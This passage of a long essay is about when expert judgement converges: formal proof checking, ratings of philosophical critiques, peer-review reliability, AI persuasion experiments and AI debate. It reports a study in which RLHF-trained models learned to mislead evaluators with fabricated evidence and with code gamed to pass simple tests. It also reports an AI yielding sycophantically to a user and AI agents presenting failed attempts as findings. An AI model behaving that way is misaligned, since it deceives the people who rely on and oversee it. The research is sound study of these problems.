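Once such code exists, checking it can be very quick. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof had about 17 million lines, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) describes the checks. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human fully understands the proof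 yet. Mochizuki's proof is far shorter, but people can accept that Alpöge's is valid without understanding it or trusting him.

People did have to agree on what he had proved. Checkers compared his claim with the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that statement well before the proof existed. The comparison is essential because Lean checks a proof only against the claim as written. Suppose someone wants to define *n* as even if *n* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*, but leaves out the 2. Lean will then accept a valid proof that 3 is even, and the kernel can't catch the mistake because the code doesn't contain what people mean by "even".

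OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 is a more respectable example of the same problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a million-dollar prize problem asks whether they can ever break down. The official wording allows an outside force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's model found a breakdown that depends on a very contrived force. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that the proof passed Lean and checkers that members of the community had built themselves. But most experts cared about the case without a force, and Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that three mathematicians soon showed that OpenAI's method can't be extended to it. Lean could not have caught the error, if it was one, because it was in the problem statement, which people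 wrote in 2000.

The abc conjecture is easy to state in Lean, so a complete formal proof would end any doubt about whether it is true. But a successful formalization of Mochizuki's papers might not end the argument about whether he had proved it, and a failed attempt would settle even less. If the successful version needed a new idea at Corollary 3.12, his critics could say he had never had a proof, and his supporters could say the idea was there all along.

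### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model had written them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one might contain errors.

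The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one proof had a sign error and the other two depended on that proof. It also revised 14 more. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but the true error rate is probably higher because this counts only problems found within a day.

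If a result has a Lean proof, a sceptical mathematician can rerun the check, look for gaps and added assumptions, and read the formal claim and its definitions, which are usually a very small part of the code. Otherwise she has to follow the whole argument, and a single wrong sign may invalidate it. If each family has one main result, about 215 main results still have to be checked this way. A Lean proof covers only the formal version of a result, so the accompanying manuscript can still contain mistakes.

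Neither kind of check shows whether a result is new or worth knowing. The mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found a manuscript on a problem he had long thought especially interesting. He told her that as a referee he would have rejected the manuscript immediately because he couldn't make sense of the text (reported in 24tv.ua, *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, 2026).

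## Whether expert judges agree on the quality of an argument

Mathematicians can check a proof with software, but they still have to judge for themselves whether the result is worth having. Philosophers have to rely on their own judgment for nearly everything. They may judge well even where they never agree on the answers, since two people who disagree about free will can still agree that one paper on it is good and another is confused. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith relies on this kind of agreement in his work on AI safety.

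Theist and atheist philosophers rated the same arguments about God differently, which suggests that expert judges don't agree well on the quality of an argument. But these were famous arguments, and the philosophers had long accepted or rejected their conclusions. Judges might agree more about a specific objection to a specific text.

### Rating objections instead of conclusions

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) collects 442 texts that each defend a position, on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety, and 951 critiques of them. AI models wrote about half of the critiques.

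The researchers think that context makes an objection easier to judge. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, but only for worlds with a finite amount of happiness. Bob objects that the theory fails when the amount is infinite. His objection is nearly irrelevant to what Alice wrote, and people can see this whatever they think of utilitarianism.

Raters gave each critique several scores from 0 to 1. Centrality measures how much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false, and strength measures how far the critique refutes those claims. A reader who had found the position convincing should lower her confidence in it by a fraction equal to the product of the two, which is a quarter if both are 0.5. Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true, and clarity is how well a careful reader can determine its meaning. Two minor scores cover irrelevant material and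 whether the critique sticks to a single issue. For the overall score, raters start with centrality times strength and then adjust for insight, errors and clarity.

One argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts, which many philosophers since David Hume have thought impossible. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Neither premise seems to be a moral claim, because the first is about what someone believes and the second is about whether her beliefs are true.

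One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only reports Dahlia's belief, and someone who thinks Bertie should stay single can accept it. Another critique is that the second premise contains the "ought". If all of Dahlia's beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do, and that is a moral claim. The table gives the scores from Oesterheld, Cooper and Chi Nguyen, in that order.

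| Score | Critique of the first premise | Critique of the second premise |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.90, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

The agreement is impressive, especially since both critiques sound plausible at first. But agreement should come easily here, because the example is close to a logic exercise. The example is also less settled than the scores make it look, since the argument goes back to a 1995 article by the philosopher Mark Nelson, who defended it and would presumably not have given the second critique full marks.

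### What eight hours of discussion did

Cooper and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of ratings as a weighted average of the differences between them. The overall score counts for half, centrality times strength for a fifth, clarity and correctness for a tenth each, and the two minor scores for a twentieth each. If the human rater found a critique too unclear, only clarity and the overall score count. On the critique of the first premise, Oesterheld differed from Cooper only by 0.2 on correctness, so their distance is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 mistakenly rated this critique highly, giving it 0.9 for strength, 1.0 for correctness and 0.9 overall. Its distance from Cooper is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.73.

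Four people rated a random set of 52 critiques without seeing each other's scores, and two others rated 43 and 23 of them. The group then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings. They were told to change a score only because of a reason, not because others disagreed. The table shows how far the closest and furthest raters were from the average of everyone's final ratings. It also includes GPT-5, the OpenAI model that came closest to the human ratings.

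| Ratings | Critiques that all six people rated | All 52 critiques |
|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.064 to 0.149 | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| After discussion | 0.044 to 0.065 | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.153 | 0.169 |

The distances after discussion understate the disagreement, because each person's own scores are included in the average. With four raters, the distance from the average of the other three would be about a third larger.

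Most of the large early disagreements arose because raters read the text differently or disagreed about how much detail a refutation needs. After discussion, every pair of raters was within 0.3 of each other on nearly all of these, but three disagreements stayed large. In one of the three, the raters still found each other's interpretations implausible.

Another critique was of the claim that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, because only interference by others can do that. The critic compared someone born without legs with someone whose legs the government removes at birth, and found it odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling the raters found the comparison. The last critique was of a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary.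 The critic objected that people have a right to choose where they live. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, because the raters disagreed about whether anyone making this proposal would already have taken that objection into account.

The dispute about freedom is the most damaging to the idea behind the dataset. Whether someone finds that comparison convincing is hard to separate from what she already thinks freedom is, so rating the critique is nearly the same as taking a side. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this problem but found that it caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation did. They also report that, for one critique, raters with opposite views of its conclusion ended up largely agreeing on its strength. This is what the idea predicts, but a single critique is limited evidence.

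### A small group of raters

Discussion can make people conform even when they have promised to listen only to reasons, but one result suggests that conformity wasn't the main cause of agreement here. Cooper rechecked most of her scores before she saw anyone else's, and her distance from the eventual average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She had AI ratings for comparison but thought they helped little. Even after the discussion, no rater was closer than 0.058 on the full set, so most of her movement towards the group's final view came before the group met. The result looks slightly better than it is because the average includes her own final scores. A cleaner test would have two groups discuss the same critiques separately and compare their conclusions.

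The choice of raters is a bigger concern. There were only six, and four of them now work together at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They share an interest in decision theory and a style of argument that many philosophers would find unfamiliar. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and most critiques have no other rating, so the dataset largely records one careful person's judgement. The team called the dataset "half-baked" in their announcement, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, though they had sometimes spent more than half an hour on a single critique.

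Agreement looks weaker when Cooper is compared with one other rater at a time on all the critiques they both rated, including those among the 52. Oesterheld's scores for 209 critiques differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average. The average difference was 0.151 for Nguyen and 0.159 for Alexander Kastner, who each rated over a hundred critiques.

Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models propose definitions of 20 concepts, attack them with counterexamples and repair them. Human experts then judged whether the counterexamples were valid, and their verdicts were moderately consistent with each other. That is a fairly modest level of agreement, given that judging counterexamples is one of the most common tasks in analytic philosophy.

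### AI models as judges

Cooper and colleagues also used the ratings to test AI models. They took pairs of critiques of the same position and checked whether a model ranked them in the same order as Cooper. The error for a reversed pair is the difference between her two overall scores, for a tie it is half that difference, and for a correct order it is zero. Random answers gave an average error of 0.173. Of the models available in 2025, GPT-5 had the lowest average error at 0.080, followed by OpenAI's o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090.

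Letting a model "think" through a problem at length before answering did not reliably help. It lowered Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes were within the margin of error. The researchers guess that companies train this skill mainly on mathematics and programming, where they can check the answers, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy.

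In a small, newer experiment reported in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050 when it reasoned before rating and 0.065 when it gave a number immediately. This need not contradict the earlier result, because the newer experiment compared reasoning with no reasoning at all, while the 2025 models wrote out some reasoning even with "thinking" turned off.

In the same experiment, a smaller model, Qwen 3.6-27B, was trained on several hundred of the human ratings. Before training, it gave scores of 0.9 or more to 29% of the worst AI-written critiques in one test set and to 10% of the worst human-written ones. After training, it gave such scores to none of them. Its scores also moved closer to the human ratings on critiques it had not seen, even when these had been reworded. The ratings must therefore follow a consistent pattern that a model can learn, though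 that pattern could reflect either good judgement or Cooper's taste.

By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques, and Cooper had rated all but 16 of them (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, 2026). The team now scores each model by correlating its overall ratings with the human ones and multiplying by 100 (Epoch AI). Because human ratings are noisy, the team expects even an ideal judge to score only about 85. The best models are still well below that, but the team loosely expects them to start approaching it within about a year. On an index that combines this test with two others, Claude Opus 5 leads with 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of 91. Anthropic, which makes Claude, collaborated on the project.

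### Three psychiatrists

Experts in another field agreed much less when they rated AI's answers to people with mental health problems. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists practised with a rating scale together for 90 minutes, then scored 360 such answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and the likelihood of harm.

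The researchers measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the items rather than from the judges or chance. It is 1 if the judges always agree, and by a common convention anything under 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists' agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on the eight qualities and 0.27 overall. They disagreed more about answers on suicide and self-harm, despite the much higher stakes, than about answers on attention disorders.

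The ceiling of 85 allows a rough comparison with the ratings of critiques. If an ideal judge's scores would correlate at 0.85 with the human ratings, and the remaining errors are random, the ratings have a reliability of 0.85², or about 0.72, which is far above 0.27. However, this calculation counts any bias the raters share as good judgement.

Part of this contrast also comes from the items being judged. Reliability is low when items are about equally good, because even small disagreements are large relative to the real differences. The psychiatrists' scores differed from one another's average by about half a point, or about 13% of the scale's range. In the test of 52 critiques, the first ratings differed from the final average by 8 to 13% of the scale. By this crude measure, the psychiatrists were not much further apart. But they were comparing answers from four capable chatbots, while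 the critiques ranged from worthless to devastating.

But some of the psychiatrists' disagreement came from using different standards, not from small differences between chatbots. When rating whether an answer made the AI's limits clear, one psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2, because she wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first nearly always gave a 2. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such scores produces a standard that no psychiatrist holds. More precise instructions could have specified which standard to use, but could not have shown which was better for patients.

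### Referees and grant panels

There is much more evidence about scientists, who have judged each other's work in large numbers for decades. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of journal referees, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The intraclass correlation between referees averaged 0.34. Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible improvement over chance agreement the referees achieved, averaged 0.17. If two referees each recommend half of the papers, they would agree on 50% by chance and on about 58% with a kappa of 0.17.

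The average of several referees' ratings is more reliable than a single referee's rating. If one rating has reliability *r*, the average of *k* ratings has reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). A journal whose referees have a reliability of 0.34 would need to average five referees' ratings to reach the 0.72 estimated for the ratings of critiques.

The best-known study of grants is by Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon (1981). According to Harnad, who criticised their report for omitting important details, they took 25 funded and 25 unfunded proposals to the US National Science Foundation in each of three fields and had new reviewers judge them. They concluded that a second group of equally qualified reviewers would reverse 25 to 30% of the decisions. Since half of the proposals had been funded, tossing a coin would reverse 50%, so the decisions were about halfway between perfectly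 consistent and random.

The study covered two fields in the natural sciences as well as economics, so it also allows a comparison between them. Cicchetti (1993) calculated the referees' agreement in each field in *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions*. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, a literature review, cites further figures, including results from one study that covered both the sciences and the humanities.

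| Work that the experts judged | Reliability of a single judge |
|---|---|
| Journal manuscripts, 48 studies | 0.34 |
| Grant proposals in economics | 0.36 to 0.37 |
| Grant proposals in solid-state physics | 0.32 to 0.34 |
| Grant proposals in chemical dynamics | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Grant proposals in medicine | 0.23 |
| Grant proposals in the humanities and social sciences | 0.21 |
| Grant proposals in the sciences | 0.19 |

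Economists agreed slightly more than physicists and chemists did, and reviewers in the humanities and social sciences agreed about as much as those in the sciences. Neither comparison shows more agreement in the natural sciences, which fits Cole's later finding that researchers in different fields disagree about recent work to a similar extent. The review also mentions a study that found a reliability of 0.80 using a different method, so the low figures are not universal.

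It is also unclear what would make reviewers agree more. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and tested factors such as the reviewers' expertise, their experience and the research area. Most of the effects were small.

Referees have a harder job than Cooper's group did, because they have to judge whether work is important as well as sound, and they mostly see papers and proposals that their authors already thought good enough to submit. These two differences probably explain much of the gap between the referees' agreement of 0.34 and the group's 0.72. They are also a reason not to expect agreement as high as 0.72 on whole philosophical papers.

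### Philosophers on philosophy

None of these figures is for philosophy alone. *How Professors Think* (2009), by the sociologist Michèle Lamont, discusses philosophy separately. It draws on interviews with members of panels that award grants and fellowships across the humanities and social sciences. Historians largely agreed on what good work in their field looks like, while literary scholars were divided about whether there are shared standards. The panels had trouble with philosophy because some philosophers thought that only philosophers could properly judge philosophical work, and panellists from other fields often found that work obscure or pointless.

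This is a disagreement between philosophers and outsiders, so it doesn't show that philosophers disagree with each other. If anything, people who think only their colleagues can judge their work must believe that those colleagues share some standard. But the disagreement matters to anyone who wants non-specialists to evaluate philosophy.

In 2012 another sociologist, Kieran Healy, analysed the individual ratings behind the Philosophical Gourmet Report, a ranking of philosophy departments based on a survey of philosophers. He found a good deal of agreement about which departments were best, which suggests that philosophers can agree about who is good at philosophy even when they disagree about questions such as free will.

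But the ranking's organisers chose the raters, mostly from the analytic tradition. The raters also knew the departments' reputations and had probably seen earlier editions, so their answers were far from independent. A philosopher can rate a department highly because everyone else does, without having read much of its members' work. Referees usually judge a single piece of work before they hear what anyone else thinks of it, so they agree less, but their agreement is more informative.

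On this evidence, philosophers are probably not much worse than scientists at agreeing on which new work is good, partly because scientists are not very good at it either. The evidence on philosophers would be stronger if someone had measured how often referees for philosophy journals agree, and if the best results on rating arguments came from more than one small group.

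## How people judge arguments written by AI

The referees and philosophers in most of these studies judged work by people much like themselves. AI systems now also write philosophy papers, moral advice and reviews of research. A reader may not notice that an AI wrote an argument, may be convinced by it, and may end up believing something false. These risks are separate because a reader can know that an AI wrote an argument and still be convinced, and a convincing argument may be correct.

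### Telling a machine from a philosopher

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without picking the best ones. Readers then tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

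The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer 51% of the time, although the researchers had expected 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's own. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and the 98 ordinary participants did barely better than chance. This is impressive for such an old model, but participants only had to recognise Dennett's style and opinions, not judge whether an answer was good.

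In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The result shows what the public likes in moral advice, but it can't show whose advice was better, because the dilemmas people send to a newspaper have no answer key.

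Professional philosophers seem less impressed so far. In the comments on Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), Graham Harman described a suspect paper in which at least half of the sentences were little more than lists of terms. Daniel Greco, who edits and referees, wrote on Daily Nous that he had never seen a paper that he thought was good but looked AI-written, and that the ones he suspects go on for pages and say very little.

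These reports are weak evidence about how good AI-written philosophy can be, because editors notice the papers that read badly and might mistake a good one for human work. The Journal of Controversial Ideas uses detection software to find AI-written papers, but one of its editors asks in Delo's *Strokovna revija* why a journal should reject a paper that the best human and AI reviewers agree is good enough.

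The *AI Philosophy Competition* may give better evidence. It invited essays written mainly by AI. The deadline is 31 October 2026, and results are due at the end of January. The judges include David Chalmers, Greco and Kenny Easwaran, another editor who commented on Daily Nous. They will know that AI wrote most of each essay and will compare the essays only with each other, so the results won't show whether philosophers would prefer AI essays to human ones.

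### Outtalking the world champions

A text's persuasiveness is much easier to measure than its quality as philosophy. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders of varying skill. Each participant rated her agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The platform randomly assigned her a human or an AI without revealing which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

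The researchers recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies, got about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers simply told the AI models to persuade by giving information. The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI models moved it.

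| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This improved their results by about one point, which could be chance, and left the AI ahead. The models normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly human length and speed, they did no better than the coached debaters.

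AI also raised more money than human canvassers. People could donate from a £1 bonus, and canvassers from a firm that had collected donations for Save the Children increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

Most of this persuasion wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. This fits Coppock's finding that much of the effect of a political argument disappears within days. But the fading does little to protect referees and grant panels, because they usually decide soon after reading, when the effect is strongest.

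### Persuasive and wrong

The slowed-down AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. Across 13 groups of conversations with humans and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive a group was, compared with only 75% for the number of accurate claims. The comparison between groups can't prove that the claims made the conversations persuasive, but it fits the experiment with the slowed-down AI.

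Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were associated just as strongly as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot.

More persuasive messages need not be less accurate. Some of the models made more accurate claims than the humans did, and others were far less accurate. But an earlier study by Hackenburg's team, published in Science in 2025, found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A company that selects models for persuasiveness could therefore unintentionally get less truthful ones.

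Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this worry in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually involves having people rate a model's answers, training a second program to predict their ratings, and then training the model to score well with that program. Wen and colleagues applied RLHF to two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and one that wrote computer programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program.

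| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, feedback specific to the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general feedback | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more correct, so almost all of the extra approval was undeserved. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained. They spent at least as much time on the trained models' work as on the untrained models' work. The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers had fewer contradictions. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run.

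The programming result is less surprising given that the training rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. The models were also far weaker than today's, and three minutes is very little time to check a long passage. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, the models became more correct and misled people much less often, so the problem came from the feedback rather than from training in general. That remedy requires knowing the right answers, and for most of philosophy nobody knows them. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that people talking to much stronger models still can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

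An AI can also win approval by agreeing with the reader. In *Ravens and robots* (2026), the economist John Quiggin describes a discussion with OpenAI's Deep Research about a paradox by the philosopher Carl Hempel. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a white shoe seems to be evidence that ravens are black. Most philosophers who have written about this accept that it is, though only very weak evidence. Quiggin disagrees. The AI defended the majority view vigorously, pointed him to useful references and made him refine his argument, but it eventually agreed with him, which he says is usual. Its objections were useful whatever it concluded, but its final agreement is hardly evidence that he is right.

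### Judging a debate between AIs

One proposed remedy is to have the judge hear arguments from opposing sides. Julian Michael and colleagues tried this in 2023 with questions about long stories. Two people who could read the story argued for different answers, and a judge who could see only the passages they quoted from it chose between them. Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI models as debaters in 2024. In both studies, judges were right more often after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser.

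Khan and colleagues also found that judges answered correctly more often when the debaters were more persuasive. This seems to conflict with the experiments on persuasion, but participants in those experiments heard only one side. In a debate, a persuasive debater can also expose the opponent's mistakes, which is presumably easier when the opponent is wrong.

The single advisers in these studies argued for the right answer only half the time, so trusting them was no better than guessing. They are a reasonable stand-in for an AI that misleads people as often as it helps them, but ordinary users consult a model that gives its best answer. If that model is right 90% of the time, someone who simply believes it will be too, so a debate is worthwhile only if it does better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which extra help for human judges brought no overall gain over consulting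 a model that was free to choose its answer. It also reports that no known published test with human judges and a modern model had shown any such method to do better.

Debate between AIs has worked fairly well when the judges already have opinions on the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Among those who generally accepted the scientific consensus, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate between AIs but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a conversation with a single AI adviser. Debate improved sceptics' accuracy less, but it made them less overconfident.

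The newest results are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used ten scientific and technological discoveries, and judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, but the rise there, from 51% to 58%, could easily be chance (*p* = 1.0). *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), in which 369 people used a debate to work out who was guilty in a story, reached a more pessimistic conclusion.

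Nearly all of these experiments use questions with known answers so that researchers can count the judges' mistakes. This limits what we can learn from them about philosophy. A quotation can expose a debater who misreports a story, and data can refute a false claim about a vaccine. But two debaters on free will may have all their facts right and still disagree about how much a consideration matters, as Cooper's raters did over whether poverty reduces freedom. Debate might help there too, by raising objections the judge had missed, but an experiment that scores accuracy can't measure this without an accepted answer.

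### Experts judging AI work in their own field

Some experts have judged AI-written criticism of research, which is closer to conceptual work than questions about a story are. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports a study by Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard. They collected 134 reviews of draft papers from a service that pays its reviewers well, and had a Claude model review the same papers. Three former journal editors compared ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. The political scientist Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, thinks King and Worthington overclaim, and ten pairs is a small sample. An editor can also see that a review is clear and thorough without checking whether its criticisms are correct.

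*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a more detailed comparison, did find errors. In this study, 45 scientists rated individual criticisms in reviews of papers from Nature and its sister journals. They judged reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to be at least as good as the best human review for nearly half of the papers. The AI reviews raised important problems more often than the human ones, but they also contained more criticisms that were factually wrong.

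Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used judges who knew the subject even better. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running costs and further money for experiments. The original researchers, who had already spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' papers as conference referees would.

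The graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, reviewed the literature well and started from ideas much like the researchers' own. But they gave up their best ideas after small tests and then presented the failures as findings. For example, after a few unsuccessful attempts to use a model's internal signals, one agent concluded that no such signals would work. Viet Nguyen, the researcher who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both graders also found the writing very hard to follow.

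These judgements have weaknesses. The graders saw only two papers and knew that AI had written them, and people who have answered a question one way may dislike a different approach. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways, but stronger models have appeared since. Kirgis and colleagues have published the reviews so that others can check whether the graders were fair.

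They chose this method because they don't trust blind peer review to test AI research. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can exploit this inconsistency by submitting many papers and reporting only the successes. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, submitting ten gives a developer about a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted.

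The agents' own AI review tool never recommended accepting their papers, and it raised several of the objections that human experts later made. But it listed the fatal objections next to many trivial ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important, mostly responding by adding caveats. We can't tell how well the tool recognises good work, since it never had a good paper to review.

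## What separates the disputes that closed from those that stayed open

Geologists gave too much weight to objections to continental drift that were correct but not fatal, much like the AI agents that treated fatal and trivial objections alike. The geologists discovered this only after getting measurements from the sea floor. Comparing continental drift with eight other cases may show why geologists got such a correction and others did not.

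| Case | Check available | Delay before the answer | Convergence | Accuracy | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big questions of philosophy | Argument only | No answer yet | Little from 2009 to 2020 | Unknown | Unknown for referees; about 0.72 in one small group rating objections |
| Existence of God | Argument only | No answer yet | Little among philosophers; American public less religious | Unknown | Theists and atheists rate the same arguments differently |
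| Moral opinion | Argument only | No answer yet | US majority reversed on same-sex relations; countries further apart on most values | Unknown | Unknown |
| Political forecasts | Events | Mostly under five years | Unknown | Experts did not clearly beat crude rules; superforecasters did better | Unknown |
| Long-range forecasts | Events | About 10 to 50 years | Unknown | Under half right for most futurists; 90% or more for specialists on nuclear status and borders | Low for Kurzweil, whose scores run from 7% to 86% |
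| Extinction risk from AI | None in time | Until 2100, or never | Little after months of discussion | Unknown | Unknown |
| Continental drift | Sea-floor measurements | About 50 years | 87% of American geologists by 1978 | Most American geologists wrong until the 1960s | Unknown |
| Meaning of quantum mechanics | Experiments on part of the question | No answer yet | None visible from 1997 to 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
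| Mochizuki's abc proof | Formal checking, not yet completed | No answer after 14 years | Most of the field doubts the proof | Unknown | Unknown |

These cases are not a random sample. Continental drift is famous because the dispute ended so clearly, and the abc dispute is famous because mathematicians rarely have disputes like it. The cases can show that an explanation is wrong, but not how often disputes of each kind end.

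Few cases have entries in both of the last two columns. We know how accurate people were only for the forecasts and continental drift, while researchers have measured agreement between judges mostly on other work, such as grant proposals. So we can't tell from these cases whether judges who agree with each other are also right more often.

The dispute over continental drift closed after ships collected evidence that both sides had to interpret in the same way. More evidence isn't always enough to close a dispute, since du Toit's thorough synthesis of the geology had persuaded few Americans. Time alone isn't enough either, since physicists have argued about quantum mechanics for twice as long as geologists argued about drift. An accepted method of checking can't settle a dispute if nobody manages to apply it, as with Corollary 3.12 of Mochizuki's proof.

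### How shared evidence brings agreement

Bayes' rule shows why it matters that people read evidence the same way. Suppose Ann thinks a claim is 80% likely and Ben thinks it is 20% likely, so her odds are 4 to 1 and his are 1 to 4. They make five independent observations, and both think each one is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Together, the observations multiply each person's odds by 3⁵, or 243, so Ann's odds become 972 to 1 and Ben's about 61 to 1.

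| Situation | Ann | Ben | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the observations | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| Both read all five as favouring the claim | 99.9% | 98.4% | 1.5 |
| Ben reads all five as counting against it | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.8 |

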